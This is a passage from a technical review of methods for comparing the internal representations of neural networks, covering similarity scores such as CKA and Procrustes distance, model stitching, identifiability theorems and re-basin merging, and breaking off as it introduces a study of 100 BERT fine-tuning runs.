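Ding and colleagues asked whether a score changes when a network's behaviour changes and stays stable when it doesn't. They first compared copies of BERT, a transformer language model, trained from different random seeds. By PWCCA, the seventh layers of two copies were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in the same copy. CKA did better, with the two seventh layers closer together than layers 7 and 4, or 7 and 10, of the same copy. By Procrustes distance, layers in the same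 copy had to be four or five layers apart before they differed more than the two seventh layers did.

They then deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until each score showed a larger difference than a change of seed did. This took about 55% of the components for PWCCA, about 85% for Procrustes distance and 97% for CKA. With 97% deleted, the accuracy of a probe for whether a film review was positive had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. CKA gives so much weight to the largest components that it can change little even when the network loses information it needs.

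Ding and colleagues collected sets of representations and measured each one's distance from the best-performing representation. They then calculated the rank correlation between this distance and the gap in performance. Some of the models had also been fine-tuned, meaning they were trained further on a specific task.

| What varied between the models | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
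|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences unlike the training data | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both training seeds | Test with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both training seeds | Test with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance was close to the best of the three measures in each of the first three rows. No measure was much use in the last two. The same was true for 100 image classifiers that differed only in seed, where the correlation with accuracy on corrupted pictures averaged 0.06 for Procrustes distance and 0.04 for CKA. A high score between two copies is therefore little help in predicting whether they will fail on the same kind of unfamiliar input.

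CKA can also fall sharply when behaviour stays the same. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) compare a representation with a copy in which some activation vectors have moved a distance *c* in one direction. If a share ρ of the vectors, at most half, stays in place, then

$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \text{mean of the unmoved vectors}\rVert^2}{\text{mean squared length of all vectors}}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

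where *D* is an estimate of how many dimensions the representation effectively uses. Subtracting the column means makes moving all the vectors but one equivalent to moving that one the other way, so the formula also covers a single outlier. With 10,000 inputs, an outlier whose original vector was of typical length, and *D* = 100, CKA would approach 0.001, even though the other 9,999 inputs keep their positions relative to one another.

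Such a shift doesn't have to change the network's output, because the next layer may not use the direction of the shift. CKA can also drop when two classes move further apart, even if the same boundary still separates them with the same margin. Davari and colleagues then modified networks to make CKA high or low without substantially changing what the networks did.

These examples show that a low CKA value is weak evidence of a difference in function, even when it reflects a real change in the distances between inputs. The problem also arises without deliberate manipulation. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few dominant inputs explained the high CKA between later layers of large networks.

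### Benchmarks of the measures

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a larger benchmark that applies 24 measures to 14 architectures and seven datasets of pictures, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers linked by citations). Two of its six tests check whether a score tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions between copies with different seeds. Three check whether the score separates groups of models trained differently, for example on true labels and on random ones. The last checks whether nearby layers score as more similar than distant ones.

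No measure ranked first for every type of data. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which compares neighbours as mutual kNN does, ranked first for images. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half, while RSA and SVCCA did not stand out.

The results for individual models vary even more. In one test, Klabunde and colleagues planted a shortcut in the training data, a cue that predicts the label with varying reliability. CKA perfectly separated image classifiers by how reliable the shortcut had been (a score of 1.00), but scored only 0.38 for BERT. PWCCA ordered the layers of BERT perfectly but scored only 0.11 for those of an image classifier. Rescaling the representations also changed the results. Two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in this step had correlations of 0.63 and −0.18 with differences in the predictions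 of one graph network.

Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully control what models learn, so two models in the same group may represent their inputs differently. The benchmark uses only the last hidden layer, except in the layer-order test. Later work has not produced a clear winner either. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which tests new measures on *ReSi* and a second benchmark, reports that performance depends heavily on the task.

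Wu and colleagues judged measures by how well they separated families of models, such as convolutional networks and transformers, among 35 image models. They calculated *d*′, which is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores. RSA had the highest value (3.95), followed by soft matching, a form of unit matching that allows fractional assignments (3.59), Procrustes distance (3.03) and linear regression (2.02). Among the methods that fit one representation to another, those that allowed more freedom in the fit separated the families less clearly.

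Wu and colleagues assume that model families should form distinct clusters, but they note that models from different families may converge. If universality held across architectures, a measure that found little difference between the families could be more accurate than one that separated them clearly. Kornblith and colleagues' test has the opposite bias, because it favours measures that score separately trained copies as similar.

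### What a single score can establish

If enough inputs are tested, a high score shows that two layers agree on those inputs in the relations the measure compares. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA became stable with 10,000 pictures, though one that emphasises small distances needed 30,000. According to *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026), CKA depends on the ratio of units to inputs and can show similarity that isn't there. Greater width or depth can also inflate scores, so some researchers subtract a baseline calculated from shuffled inputs.

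Two layers that agree in one respect may not agree in others. As You and colleagues point out, mutual kNN can rise without the distances between neighbours becoming more alike. None of these scores identifies a shared feature or circuit, so two layers could have a CKA of 1 even if researchers could not name anything that either represents.

A low score can't show that two networks use different information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines two representations as equivalent if each contains all the information about the input that the other does. Equivalent representations are equally useful for any task that depends only on the input, if the method of reading them is powerful enough. Representations can also support the same answers without being equivalent, because two classifiers can discard different irrelevant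 details, such as the colour of a background.

The guarantee applies to exact equivalence, and Ding and colleagues' deletion experiment shows how much useful information can disappear while CKA remains high. Almudévar and Ortega also argue that similarity depends on the method of comparison, since two representations that no rotation can match may be equivalent under a more flexible map. Model stitching tests more directly whether one network can use another's representation, by connecting the two and measuring the combined network's performance.

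## Joining two networks by model stitching

Model stitching replaces the first layers of one network with those of another and measures how much accuracy drops. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced it in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* to test whether different image networks capture the same visual information. They trained a small map to connect the two parts, because a direct exchange would fail if one network's units were a reordering or rotation of the other's.

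### The procedure and the penalty

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed the test into a general measure. To find out whether the first ℓ layers of network B can replace the first ℓ layers of network A, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Freeze the weights of both trained networks. Keep the first ℓ layers of B and the layers of A that come after layer ℓ.
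2. Connect the two halves with a simple map *s*. For convolutional networks this is usually a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map at every position in the picture. For transformers, the same linear map applies to every token.
3. Train *s*, and nothing else, on the task.
4. Measure the joined network's error on test inputs and subtract A's own error.

The difference is the stitching penalty:

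$$\text{penalty} = \min_{s}\ \mathcal{L}(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ B_{\le\ell}) - \mathcal{L}(A)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the error rate, and each function takes the output of the one to its right as input. A penalty of 3 percentage points means that the exchange lowers accuracy by 3 points. If the penalty is negative, A is more accurate with B's layers than with its own.

The map has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched the lower half of an untrained network into a trained one. The penalty was high at later layers but low at the first few, where a linear map can apparently make up for the missing training. A low penalty at the first few layers is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

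Differences that lower a similarity score such as CKA may not affect stitching. If someone added 1,000 units of random noise to a layer, CKA would fall, but the stitching map could give those units zero weight. The penalty also depends on the direction of stitching, since B's layers may work in A when A's don't work in B.

### Early layers are easier to exchange than late ones

Lenc and Vedaldi stitched three networks into AlexNet, which had an error rate of 43% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One had also been trained on ImageNet, one on photographs of scenes, and one on a mixture of the two. The table shows the joined networks' error rates on ImageNet.

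| Cut after convolutional layer | Lower layers from ImageNet | From the mixture | From scenes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Without a map between the halves, the error was above 99%. Adding a map made the first two layers nearly interchangeable, whatever data the network had been trained on. Even with a map, using the scene network's fifth layer raised the error by 22 points, three times the increase for the network trained on the same data as AlexNet. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers describe an image in general terms and later ones are more specific to the task.

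### Seeds, training objectives and amounts of data

Bansal and colleagues first compared networks that differed only in their random seeds. They tested six designs, including convolutional networks with 18 and 164 layers and a vision transformer, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The penalty was at most about 3 points at any layer, although CKA between such networks varied and could fall to 0. Networks trained on separate sets of pictures gave a similar result.

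They then stitched together networks trained with different objectives. Three networks learned from ImageNet pictures without labels, except for a simple classifier added at the end. Stitching their layers into a network trained with labels lowered accuracy by at most 5 points. In a similar CIFAR-10 experiment, the drop was at most 3 points, while CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer.

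Less informative labels also had little effect on the earlier layers. Bansal and colleagues trained one network only to tell animals from objects, and others on partly random labels. When up to 50% of the labels were random, the first half of a network's layers worked about as well in a standard network as the standard network's own layers. This was not true when all the labels were random.

Bansal and colleagues trained networks on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 pictures and stitched the lower layers of each into the 10,000-picture network. Layers from the 25,000-picture network improved its accuracy. The amount of data made little difference to the first few layers and the most difference to the middle ones. They therefore trained about half the layers of a network, at the bottom and the top, on only 5,000 pictures, then froze those layers and trained the rest on the full dataset. Its accuracy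 came within 2 or 3 points of that of a normally trained network.

Wider networks improved narrower ones in the same way, but the reverse exchange did not help. Bansal and colleagues took these results as evidence that successful networks learn similar representations and that networks with more resources learn better versions of them.

### Joining networks without a trained map

Moschella and colleagues proposed a way to avoid the map in 2022. Their relative representations describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of other inputs, called anchors, instead of by its activations. If **e**(*x*) is the activation vector for input *x*, and *a*₁ to *a*ₖ are the anchors, the relative representation is

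$$\mathbf{r}(x) = \big(\cos(\mathbf{e}(x),\mathbf{e}(a_1)),\ \dots,\ \cos(\mathbf{e}(x),\mathbf{e}(a_k))\big)$$

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Both networks must use the same anchors. A second half that has learned to work from one network's list of similarities can then receive the other network's list with no further training.

The method is exact when the two activation spaces differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. Suppose the anchors in the two-unit network from the first section are an Arabic text at (5, 0) and a Hebrew text at (0, 5). A third text at (3, 4) has similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 to the anchors. In the rotated network, the anchors are at (4, −3) and (3, 4) and the third text is at (4.8, 1.4), which leaves the similarities unchanged. Tripling the second unit's activations in the original network would instead change them to 0.24 and 0.97.

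Almudévar and Ortega describe the idea as two representations being interchangeable because they preserve the same distances and angles, even if their coordinates differ. Stitching that succeeds without a trained map is therefore evidence of shared geometry, unlike stitching that succeeds with a flexible map.

### Stitches that should have failed

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, tested whether stitching could distinguish between layers. They trained 16 small convolutional networks with slightly different designs on CIFAR-10 and stitched every layer of each network into every layer of every other. A layer worked well in place of every layer at the same or an earlier relative depth, including layers near the start of the network, and accuracy was often close to the original 90%. The researchers had expected each layer to work well only in place of its counterpart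 and perhaps a few neighbours.

Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. A late layer might retain all the information the receiving half needs, which could be little more than the image's class. Alternatively, the map might produce activations that differ greatly from the receiving half's usual ones but still lead to the right answer. They tested the second explanation by measuring this difference, but the result was inconclusive.

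Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, provided stronger evidence for it. They compared two ways of fitting the map from layer *i* of B to layer *j* of A. Task loss matching, the usual method, makes the joined network's answers as accurate as possible, while direct matching brings the mapped activations as close as possible to A's own:

$$\text{task loss: } \min_s\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{loss}\big(A_{>j}(s(B_{\le i}(x))),\,y\big)\big] \qquad \text{direct: } \min_s\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert s(B_{\le i}(x)) - A_{\le j}(x)\rVert$$

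Here *y* is the correct label, which direct matching does not use. Balogh and Jelasity repeated Kornblith and colleagues' test of matching corresponding layers across networks, using ten convolutional networks and ten vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They also compared layers within a single network, where each layer's correct match is itself.

| Method | Same network, convolutional | Same network, transformer | Two networks, convolutional | Two networks, transformer |
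|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, judged by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time for the convolutional networks and 8.3% for the transformers. Task loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself.

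Balogh and Jelasity then trained detectors to distinguish a layer's normal activations from abnormal ones. The detectors could usually separate the activations produced by task loss matching almost completely from the normal ones. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself and started from a map that changed nothing, because training had moved the map away from that perfect match to gain a little accuracy.

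Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks that represent very different information, including classifiers with very different biases, such as reliance on different visual cues. They also successfully stitched networks for unrelated tasks and types of data, and even clustered random noise, into image classifiers.

Simple geometry explains how noise could succeed. Suppose there are ten classes and the noise has one cluster for each. A linear map plus a constant can send the ten cluster centres to any ten points, as long as the centres span nine dimensions, so it can send each cluster to activations that the receiving half assigns to the right class. The same could happen with any representation that already separates the classes. Bansal and colleagues' check with an untrained network would not reveal this problem, because an untrained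 network doesn't separate the classes.

### Three proposed repairs

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching. When it gave high accuracy, the mapped activations were also normal. Across 12 settings in a version of Ding and colleagues' comparison with probe accuracy, rank correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 for direct matching and from 0.63 to 0.99 for CKA.

Direct matching can be too strict, however, because it penalizes differences that the later layers ignore. Hernandez and colleagues could not get high accuracy from maps fitted to the target activations, even with several times as much training. Lenc and Vedaldi had earlier found a similar problem with maps meant to undo the effect of turning pictures upside down. From the third layer on, maps fitted to the activations reproduced them more closely than maps trained on the task, but led to more classification errors.

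Almudévar and Ortega propose requiring a good stitch in both directions. They prove that if A's later layers make the best possible use of A's representation, and the map can be of any kind, then a perfect stitch from B to A exists exactly when

$$I(Z_A;\,Y \mid Z_B) = 0$$

This means that A's activations $Z_A$ contain no information about the label $Y$ that B's activations $Z_B$ lack. B may contain information that A lacks, so a stitch in one direction can't show that the two are equivalent. Their score divides each joined network's accuracy by that of the network supplying its second half, and takes the lower of the two ratios. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of image networks, the two directions often gave different results.

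Requiring matches to work in both directions would rule out many of those that Hernandez and colleagues found, because stitching an early layer into a much later position usually failed. It would still accept two networks that recognise the same classes from different cues, since both contain the same information about the label.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, address that case. For each training picture, they start with random noise and adjust it until B's activations at the cut are almost the same as for the picture. A may still respond to the two very differently. They then train the map on the adjusted noise, with A's response to it as the target, and test the joined network on ordinary pictures. If A and B are insensitive to different changes in the input, the map learns the wrong targets and the joined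 network no longer agrees with A.

In the main test, A was a standard CIFAR-10 classifier. B was either A itself, a copy trained from a different seed, a network first trained without labels, or a network trained on images in which a coloured pixel revealed the class. With ordinary stitching, all four agreed closely with A in the deep layers. They also did so with direct matching, so it does not solve the problem of different cues. With the new method, agreement fell more sharply for each successive network, and for the coloured-pixel network it quickly dropped to chance.

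Ordinary stitching had another fault. When Athanasiadis and colleagues added coloured pixels that were absent from both networks' training data, the map learned to use them. The new method greatly reduced this effect. The researchers acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity, so their case rests on intuitions about which networks should count as similar. They tested only image classifiers.

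### What a successful stitch proves

A low penalty shows that B's layer retains enough information for A's later layers to perform the task on the test inputs, and that a simple map can convert this information into a form they can use. That may be enough for practical uses, such as transferring probes and SAEs between language models, where researchers can test the transferred tool directly. A low penalty does not show that the two networks share features or circuits.

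The result also depends on the task. Almudévar and Ortega stitched networks that sort pictures into 100 classes, then judged the same layers on 20 broader categories. Agreement was almost always at least as high on the broader categories, because the networks could differ in finer details without affecting the answer.

Similar geometry makes a good stitch more likely. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, a type of score that includes CKA, to derive a limit on the error after stitching. But a good stitch does not imply similar geometry, since Almudévar and Ortega often found good stitches between layers with little geometric similarity.

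Bansal and colleagues' results are therefore weaker evidence for universality than they first appear. Near the output, a low penalty may mean only that both networks separate the classes. Layers trained on more pictures may likewise produce a gain because they separate the classes better, even if they don't represent the same features. When Balogh and Jelasity joined corresponding early layers of two convolutional networks, their detectors classified the mapped activations as normal, which gives some support to the claim about seeds. But an untrained network can also do well at the first few of those layers.

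A high stitching penalty can be more informative than a low one. Balogh and Jelasity still consider task loss matching suitable for showing that two representations are not functionally similar, because it gives the map so much freedom to succeed. But the map may also fail because it was poorly trained or because the required conversion was not linear.

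## Models with the same predictions and when their representations must match

Similarity scores and stitching measure what two networks share after training. Another approach is to prove what two networks must share if they make the same predictions. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if a model's output distribution determines it, up to a stated class of transformations such as invertible linear maps.

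### A formula for classifiers and language models

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, study models that calculate the probability of an answer *y* to an input *x* as

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\mathbf{f}(x)\cdot\mathbf{g}(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(\mathbf{f}(x)\cdot\mathbf{g}(y')\big)}$$

In a language model such as GPT-2, *x* is the text so far and *y* is a possible next token. The vector **f**(*x*) is the last activation vector before the output, and **g**(*y*) is the vector the model stores for token *y*. In an image classifier, *x* is a picture, *y* is a class, and **g**(*y*) contains the output weights for that class. The dot product **f**(*x*)·**g**(*y*) is the logit of *y*.

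The probabilities depend only on the logits. Multiplying every **f**(*x*) by an invertible matrix **A**, and every **g**(*y*) by the inverse transpose of **A**, therefore changes nothing in the predictions:

$$(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{f})\cdot(\mathbf{A}^{-\top}\mathbf{g})=\mathbf{f}^\top\mathbf{A}^\top\mathbf{A}^{-\top}\mathbf{g}=\mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{g}$$

Take a classifier with three classes and a two-dimensional representation, and let **A** have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1).

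| | Original | Transformed |
|---|---|---|
| **f**(picture) | (2, 1) | (5, 1) |
| **g**(cat) | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| **g**(dog) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| **g**(truck) | (−1, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| Logits for cat, dog, truck | 2, 1, −3 | 2, 1, −3 |
| Probabilities | 73%, 27%, 0.5% | 73%, 27%, 0.5% |

The matrix does change the geometry. Suppose the original model places a second picture at (3, 1) and a third at (1, 2). The second is at a distance of 1 from the first picture, and the third is at 1.41. The matrix moves them to (7, 1) and (4, 2), which are at distances of 2 and 1.41 from the first picture's new position, so the third is now closer. Two models with identical predictions can therefore score below 1 on CKA or mutual kNN, though not on CCA, which is unaffected by any invertible linear map.

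### The linear identifiability theorem

Roeder and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this is the only freedom the two models have. Both models must have *M*-dimensional representations and give the same probability to every answer for every input. They must also satisfy a diversity condition, which requires *M* pairs of answers whose differences **g**(*y*_A) − **g**(*y*_B) are linearly independent in each model. The proof is short:

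1. For any two answers, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in both models. The denominators cancel in this ratio.
2. Taking logarithms gives (**g**′(*y*_A) − **g**′(*y*_B))·**f**′(*x*) = (**g**(*y*_A) − **g**(*y*_B))·**f**(*x*), where the primes mark the second model.
3. Collecting the *M* differences as the columns of matrices **L**′ and **L** gives **L**′ᵀ**f**′(*x*) = **L**ᵀ**f**(*x*).
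4. By the diversity condition, both matrices are invertible, so **f**′(*x*) = (**L**′ᵀ)⁻¹**L**ᵀ**f**(*x*). The same matrix works for every input.

A similar argument applies to **g**. The two models can have different architectures, because the proof doesn't depend on how a network computes **f**.

The diversity condition requires at least *M* + 1 possible answers. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and, in its smallest version, 768 dimensions, so it easily meets this requirement. An image classifier with ten classes and 64 units in the layer before the output has too few classes.

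Roeder and colleagues used SVCCA to compare the four released sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. As they had expected, the last layers were much more strongly correlated than three earlier layers. This supports the theorem only indirectly, because the four models make different predictions and have different numbers of dimensions. In smaller experiments on image patches, the similarity between retrained networks rose with training time, the amount of data and the number of hidden units.

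The theorem has two major limitations. It requires exactly equal predictions on all inputs, but separately trained models always differ slightly and may differ more on unfamiliar data. It also covers only the final representation.

### Linear properties that equivalent models share

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes the diversity condition and the requirement that both models have the same number of dimensions. Suppose the example classifier had a third coordinate in **f**(*x*), but every **g**(*y*) had a zero in that position. The coordinate would never affect a prediction, so it could contain any function of the picture. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models make the same predictions exactly when invertible linear maps connect the parts of their representations that affect predictions. The remaining parts can be completely different.

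With ten classes, at most nine dimensions can affect the predictions. This may help explain why Kornblith and colleagues estimated that two copies of their image network shared only about ten of the 64 dimensions before the output.

Marconato and colleagues then ask which linear properties must appear in all models with the same predictions if they appear in one. One example involves adding a question to a text, such as "Is the text written in English?" The model's representation of the text and question together has a part that determines the answer. In some models, a linear map plus a constant may produce this part from the representation of the text alone. A linear probe on the text alone can then recover the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If this linear relation holds in one model, and depends only on the parts of the representations that affect predictions, it holds in every model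 with the same predictions.

Equal predictions give a weaker guarantee about parallel directions. Researchers often find that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". If one model has this pattern, a model with the same predictions is guaranteed to have it only within the part of the representation that affects predictions. Outside that part, the vectors could differ so much that the pattern would disappear from the usual plots, which show the directions of greatest variation. Since the pattern appears in such plots, Marconato and colleagues suggest that the models satisfy the diversity condition, or that the architecture or training algorithm favours certain representations. Their theorem explains how models could share a linear property, but not why any model has it.

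### Close predictions with different representations

Researchers usually measure how close two sets of predictions are by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)}$$

The divergence between two models' predictions weights each answer by its probability, so even a large disagreement about very unlikely answers adds little to it. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) use this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* to construct pairs of models with almost no divergence but very different representations.

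A small version of their construction has four classes and two dimensions. The first model spaces its class vectors evenly around a circle in the order cat, dog, truck, ship, while the second uses the order cat, truck, dog, ship. Each model represents a picture by a vector of length 1 in the direction of the correct class's vector. Cat and truck are opposite in the first model but at right angles in the second, and linear maps keep opposite vectors opposite, so no linear map turns the first arrangement into the second.

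The class vectors all have the same length, ρ. Increasing ρ makes both models more confident without moving the pictures.

| For a picture of a cat | ρ = 3 | ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of cat, both models | 91% | 99.99% |
| Probability of dog, first model | 4.5% | 0.005% |
| Probability of dog, second model | 0.2% | 0.0000002% |
| KL divergence | 0.13 | 0.0005 |

In Nielsen and colleagues' simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean CCA correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001. Two models can therefore both be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training loss without having similar representations, at least when each input has a single correct answer.

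They also propose a distance for which closeness does guarantee similarity. Its main term compares log probabilities, so unlikely answers count fully:

$$\max_y\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi(y)}-\frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi'(y)}\right]}$$

Here ψ(*y*) is the standard deviation, across inputs, of the difference between the log probabilities of *y* and of a fixed reference answer. The full distance is the largest of ψ(*y*) and several related terms. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2*M*ε. For a model with *M* = 768 dimensions, this guarantee is informative only if ε is below about 0.00065.

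Nielsen and colleagues looked for the effect in classifiers they trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional final representations. In one network the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two networks had almost equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean CCA correlation between their representations was only 0.55. Their predictions were not very close, however, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, and a two-dimensional layer leaves little room for ten classes. In a second experiment, which used artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations and closer predictions, as measured by the new distance.

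Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler distance, the root mean squared difference between the two models' logits (after subtracting each input's mean logit). In the four-class example, it grows from 4.2 to 14.1 as the KL divergence shrinks. They prove that

$$\text{mean CCA}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{M\mu}$$

where μ is the variance of the logits along the least variable of the *M* directions they use. KL divergence limits the logit distance if neither model ever gives an answer a probability below some minimum τ:

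$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\ \le\ \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

A similar but weaker limit holds if only one of the two models meets this condition. With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million, which makes the guarantee useless in practice.

This matters for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's predictions. In one experiment, the teachers classified pictures of birds, and a linear probe could also predict attributes such as crest colour from the teachers' representations.

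| Model | Bird class correct | Attribute correct | Mean CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing would identify the attribute correctly 3% of the time. The students trained on KL divergence therefore matched the teacher's accuracy but lost almost all the linearly readable information about attributes. Nielsen and colleagues did not test language models, and they note that matching the logits of unlikely answers could also make a student copy noise.

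Separately trained networks may still have similar representations, and other studies have found linear similarity after ordinary training. Close predictions alone do not explain this similarity, and Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the early phase of training may contribute to it.

### Earlier layers

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend the theory to intermediate layers. They assume that the network's outputs are identifiable and that the later layers nearly preserve distances, stretching or shrinking small distances by a factor of at most 1 + *L*. The representations of two trained copies then match, after a rotation, reflection or shift, to within

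$$\varepsilon=c\,\Delta\sqrt{2L+L^2}$$

where *c* and Δ do not depend on the model. The error is zero if the later layers preserve distances perfectly, but it grows quickly. A distortion of 1% already gives 14% of *c*Δ, and a distortion of 10% gives 46%.

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is hard to test, although some common training techniques push networks towards satisfying it. A classifier that maps very different pictures of cats to nearly the same output violates it. The researchers show that when the assumption holds, independent component analysis, a method for finding statistically independent directions, can remove most of the remaining rotation. The directions in the two copies then match except for order and sign.

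### Reordering, rescaling and merging networks

The weights are much less constrained than the representations. Reordering units doesn't change the network's function, and neither does rescaling a unit whose activation function only replaces negative values with zero. For example, multiplying such a unit's incoming weights (and any constant term) by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves every output unchanged.

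These symmetries explain why averaging the weights of two good networks usually produces a bad one. The two-unit network from the first section gave outputs of 50 for an Arabic text and 25 for a Hebrew one, as did its copy with the units swapped. If the activations are simple weighted sums of the inputs, the averaged network has activations of (2.5, 2.5) for both texts and output weights of (7.5, 7.5). It outputs 37.5 for both, so its output no longer distinguishes the languages. Reordering the second network's units to match the first's before averaging would solve the problem.

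Entezari and colleagues proposed in 2021 that if the hidden units of separately trained networks were suitably reordered, the networks' weights would lie in a single basin, a region where the error stays low along the straight line from one network to the other. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed three algorithms to find such a reordering. They joined separately trained ResNets, a type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with no increase in loss along the line. But success was related to the networks' width and training time, and they also constructed a counterexample to the single-basin idea.

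Merging more than two networks is harder. The method of Ainsworth and colleagues repeatedly reorders one network's neurons to match the average of the other networks. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may lie outside any basin, since averaging networks before reordering them usually ruins their accuracy. Its method instead merges eight networks in pairs, then merges the four results in pairs, and so on, which takes more computation.

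A successful merge is evidence of more than similar geometry, because it requires matching individual units. Not every unit needs a close counterpart, since mismatching units that matter little may do no harm. Successful merges are therefore compatible with the low share of matching units in GPT-2.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Even a perfect linear map between two representations does not single out any directions as features. SAEs try to find those directions by assuming that each input activates only a few of them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, examine when this assumption leaves only one answer. They suppose that every activation vector is exactly **Dz**(*x*), where the *N* columns of **D** are feature directions and **z**(*x*) has at most *K* non-zero entries, none of them negative. They need two further conditions:

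- Different sets of active features must give clearly different activation vectors. Formally, ‖**Dv**‖ ≥ γ‖**v**‖ for some γ > 0 and every **v** with at most 2*K* non-zero entries.
- Every set of *K* features must occur together in some inputs, with strengths varied enough that they don't fall into a finite number of lower-dimensional slices.

Earlier work showed that the dictionary is then unique, apart from the order of its entries, among those with the same *N* and *K*. Peng and colleagues prove that no well-behaved dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active entries per input. A dictionary with fewer total entries would need at least 2*K* active entries for some inputs.

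Together with linear identifiability, this would support a strict form of universality for features in the final representation. If **f**′(*x*) = **Af**(*x*) and **f**(*x*) = **Dz**(*x*), then **f**′(*x*) = (**AD**)**z**(*x*), so the same features are active on the same inputs in both models and only their directions differ.

Real SAEs may not meet the conditions. They reconstruct activations only approximately. Nobody knows the true number of features or how many are active at once, so an SAE may have far too few entries or the wrong sparsity. The second condition is also hard to meet because 4,096 features have more than 10²⁹ possible sets of ten, and no training text could include them all. If two features always occur together, no method can separate them.

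Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result for SAEs that are too small. With the right sparsity, suitable data and a loss close enough to the best possible, an SAE approximately recovers the most common features first, and larger SAEs recover more. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the latents in 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE they trained. They acknowledge that the linear picture itself could be wrong, and that a reason to doubt it is that SAEs trained from different seeds learn different latents.

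## One hundred copies of BERT that generalise differently

The identifiability theorems require equal predictions on every input, but researchers usually compare models only on test data from the same source as the training data. Models with nearly equal scores on that data can behave very differently on other inputs.

### The 100 copies

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained BERT model 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

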